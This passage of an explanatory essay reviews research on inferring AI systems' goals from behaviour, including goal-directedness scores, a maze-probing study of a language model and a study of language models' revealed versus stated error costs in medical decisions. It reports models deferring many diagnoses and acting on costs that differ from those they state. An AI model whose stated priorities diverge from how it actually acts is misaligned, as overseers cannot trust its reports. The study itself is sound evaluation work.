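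This weakens the idea that we should credit a system with a goal when the goal is shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. A chess engine's scoring formula and search are much shorter than a list of all the moves it would make. But a planner that ignores its reward doesn't have to store that list. It can contain the engine's whole search and use it to produce the same moves, even though it is paired with a reward of zero.

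Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair for a human being is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for AI systems, some of which have very short planners. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stood for the true pair. But in any ordinary language, simplicity won't distinguish an agent from its perverse twin.

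People often agree about what another person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation alone.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out a perverse planner, which does the opposite. But it also treats any mistake that an agent keeps making as a preference. The small network that kept taking the same wrong road would appear to strongly prefer that road.

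Training gives a better reason to assume that a system has some competence. Reinforcement learning makes actions more frequent when they lead to higher reward, so it is unlikely to produce a system that seeks the lowest reward. This is good evidence against the perverse twin, but weaker evidence about the system's actual objective, because several things may have occurred together in training and the system may now pursue any of them.

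Observing the system under new conditions can distinguish the list program from the touring program, but not the touring program from its twin, because those two respond identically to every locked door. The system's behaviour under new conditions can surprise even an observer who knows its objective, because its choices also depend on its model of how the world works.

Bellot and colleagues give an example that we can work through with two treatments, P and Q. A medical AI tries to get as many good outcomes as possible, and it has learned perfectly that P works for three patients in five and Q for two in five. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two theories about blood pressure fit the earlier results equally well:

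| | P works for | Q works for |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Theory 2 | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

The AI will choose P if it has learned something like the first theory and Q if it has learned something like the second, and nothing it has done so far shows which one it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

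The remaining option is to look at the mechanism. The list program's code contains nothing that scores the rooms, so the pair with no reward fits it best. But reading code may not reveal a difference between the touring program and its twin, because the two descriptions may be two ways of writing the same program. Programmers often write "choose the plan with the lowest penalty" where they could have written "choose the plan with the highest score", and we wouldn't conclude from a minus sign in a chess engine's code that the engine dislikes winning.

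This makes the perverse twin less of a problem for machines than for people. If what a system wants depends only on which outcomes it works to bring about, the touring program wants arrivals no matter how its code is written. The twin is a real possibility only if something else makes an outcome good or bad for the system, such as how it feels.

### A goal or a fixed rule?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward to find. Other methods test whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule without one. One is the test by Orseau and colleagues that classified the circling object as a device. It tolerates some inefficiency, and still classified an object as an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away.

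Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agent and device explanations did worse with an object that switched targets. The object headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. When they assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the path was about a trillion times as likely under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. After they allowed for occasional changes of goal, it became hundreds of trillions of times as likely under the agent explanation.

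MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this kind of verdict with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They consider every level of success the system could have at that goal and use the one that best predicts its actions, so they don't have to assume that it pursues the goal well.

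In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and random guessing gives it 0.5. They score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always went away from it would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

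For the robot, the result depends on which goals we consider. Suppose it starts in each room equally often. If the goal can only be to end up in a particular room, the robot scores 0, because no ranking of the rooms predicts its last move better than chance. If the goal can be to make particular moves, it scores ln 3, or about 1.10, for every move, which is the maximum with three options. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does, which is Shah's argument again. They avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal, and so see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

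The score can also suggest a narrower goal than the real one. In an experiment with a simulated cliff, MacDermott and colleagues expanded the goal area from one square to as many as four. The agent still went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching only those squares better than the goal it had been given.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always describe its goal more finely. The problem gets harder with a second mouse that sees the first walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether it has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. These calculations soon become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside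 the system doesn't help, because researchers still have to decide what would count as the goal.

The score for how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour depends on how the goal is described, but it is a matter of fact once someone has specified the goal. Finer descriptions of a goal also make different predictions from one another. If a mouse ignores cheese after a large meal, "any cheese, whenever possible" was the wrong description of its goal.

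### Unwilling, unable or misinformed

A system may score low on a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it can't reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these explanations by measuring a model's abilities individually, estimating how well it could do on a larger task if it used them fully, and comparing that estimate with its actual performance. For example, a model might add up figures correctly when that is its only task but guess the total in the middle of a longer one. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this measure. The measure covers only the task in the prompt, so the models might have been pursuing something else.

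A system can also fail because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, one step at a time, towards a marked square. The model sometimes kept moving back and forth between the same squares, so they ended each run after one and a half times the number of steps in the shortest route.

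In most respects the model behaved as if it wanted to reach the marked square. It did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected the maze, and when a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs without the door might have inferred that the model wanted keys.

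They then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. These moves look more like sensible planning based on an inaccurate picture of the maze than a lack of interest in the goal.

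Some of those matches could be coincidence, since in an open maze two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. Arghal and colleagues affected the model's moves only when they changed the activations in every layer at once. So the model's mistakes may come from a faulty map, but nobody has yet shown that it uses the reconstructed one.

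### What does a missed diagnosis cost?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from preferences by asking about each. They gave four language models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In separate prompts, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

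A model's decisions can then reveal how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of having the disease, the expected costs are:

diagnose: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

rule out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

defer: 0.5

So the best decision is to defer. With these costs, a doctor should rule the disease out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. A doctor who feared missing the disease more would need a lower probability to rule it out. Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that best explained the decisions, allowing for some randomness. They could find only the ratios between the costs, because doubling all three doesn't change which decision is best.

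They then checked how often each model made the decision that its own probabilities and a given set of costs would recommend:

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it stated | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |
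| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |

The error penalties fitted to the models' decisions describe those decisions fairly well, and much better than the penalties the models stated. All four models tended to state a higher penalty for a missed disease, relative to a false alarm, than the one fitted to their decisions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose the option implied by its stated penalties less often than random picks among the three options would have. Asking about a specific patient instead of the domain in general did little to reduce the mismatch.

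High consistency is easy to achieve. A program that deferred every time would score 100%, because a deferral cost of zero would explain all its decisions. Some of the models almost always deferred in some domains. This may be partly because the prompt was worded "Can you make a decision...?" and "no" counted as deferring. A "no" may therefore mean that the model isn't qualified to decide, rather than that it has weighed the costs of a mistake.

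Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their ratios in the right direction, but the ratios often stopped short of the target or went past it. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's moved the wrong way most often.

The fitted costs did help to predict how much such instructions would improve a model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues calculated the improvement expected if each model adopted the new costs exactly, and its correlation with the actual improvement was 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs that the model had actually adopted. This is good evidence that the costs are more than a summary of past decisions.

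The results gave less support for separating beliefs from preferences. Telling the models the correct probability for each patient should have changed only their beliefs, but when Yamin and colleagues did this, the models also became more decisive, as if deferring now cost more. A prediction that assumed fixed costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, while one that allowed the costs to change had a correlation of 0.75. The costs may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so an observer who measured them with one prompt could be wrong about what the model will do with another.

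### Two mistakes and what they cost

A hospital that saw one of these models repeatedly defer cases might conclude that the model aimed to avoid misdiagnoses. It might then add a risk calculator to the prompt and expect the model to stay just as cautious. This prediction about how the model would handle patients would be false, because the hospital inferred a goal from what may have been only a response to a question.

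Mistaking a loop for evidence of a goal can also lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. If they thought a reasoning model repeated a sentence because it valued repetition, they might change its reward, even though raising the temperature or improving its training examples would work better. They might also spend money guarding against imagined plans, or give up useful work to satisfy wishes the model doesn't have.

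The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real objective because the choices are untidy. GPT-5 with high reasoning departed from its fitted costs in about a quarter of cases, but if those costs put too little weight on missed disease, the model would still fail many patients in the same way. The object that changed balloons had a goal at every moment, and the maze model may have made bad moves because it was pursuing a goal with an inaccurate map. With better information or more ability, such systems would pursue their goals more effectively, so an objective that does little harm now could do more later. Dismissing a system's preferences could also wrong the system, if those preferences matter morally.

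Andrews proposes penalising inconsistent choices during training, which could make a system's objective easier to infer. He stresses that the penalty doesn't affect which objective the system ends up with, and that a perfectly consistent system could have a terrible one.

Someone deciding whether a loop reflects a goal can assume that it does, rule a goal out, or run another test before deciding. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed goal as a loss of 20 and another test as a loss of 0.5. They should then rule a goal out only if its probability is below 2.5%, and assume one only if it is above 50%. For a robot that tours three rooms, a missed goal might do no more harm than a false alarm, and then another test would never be better than going with the likelier answer. For a system that controls a power station, another test is worth running even when a goal seems unlikely.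 The easiest test is often to change what the loop achieves and see whether the system still repeats it.
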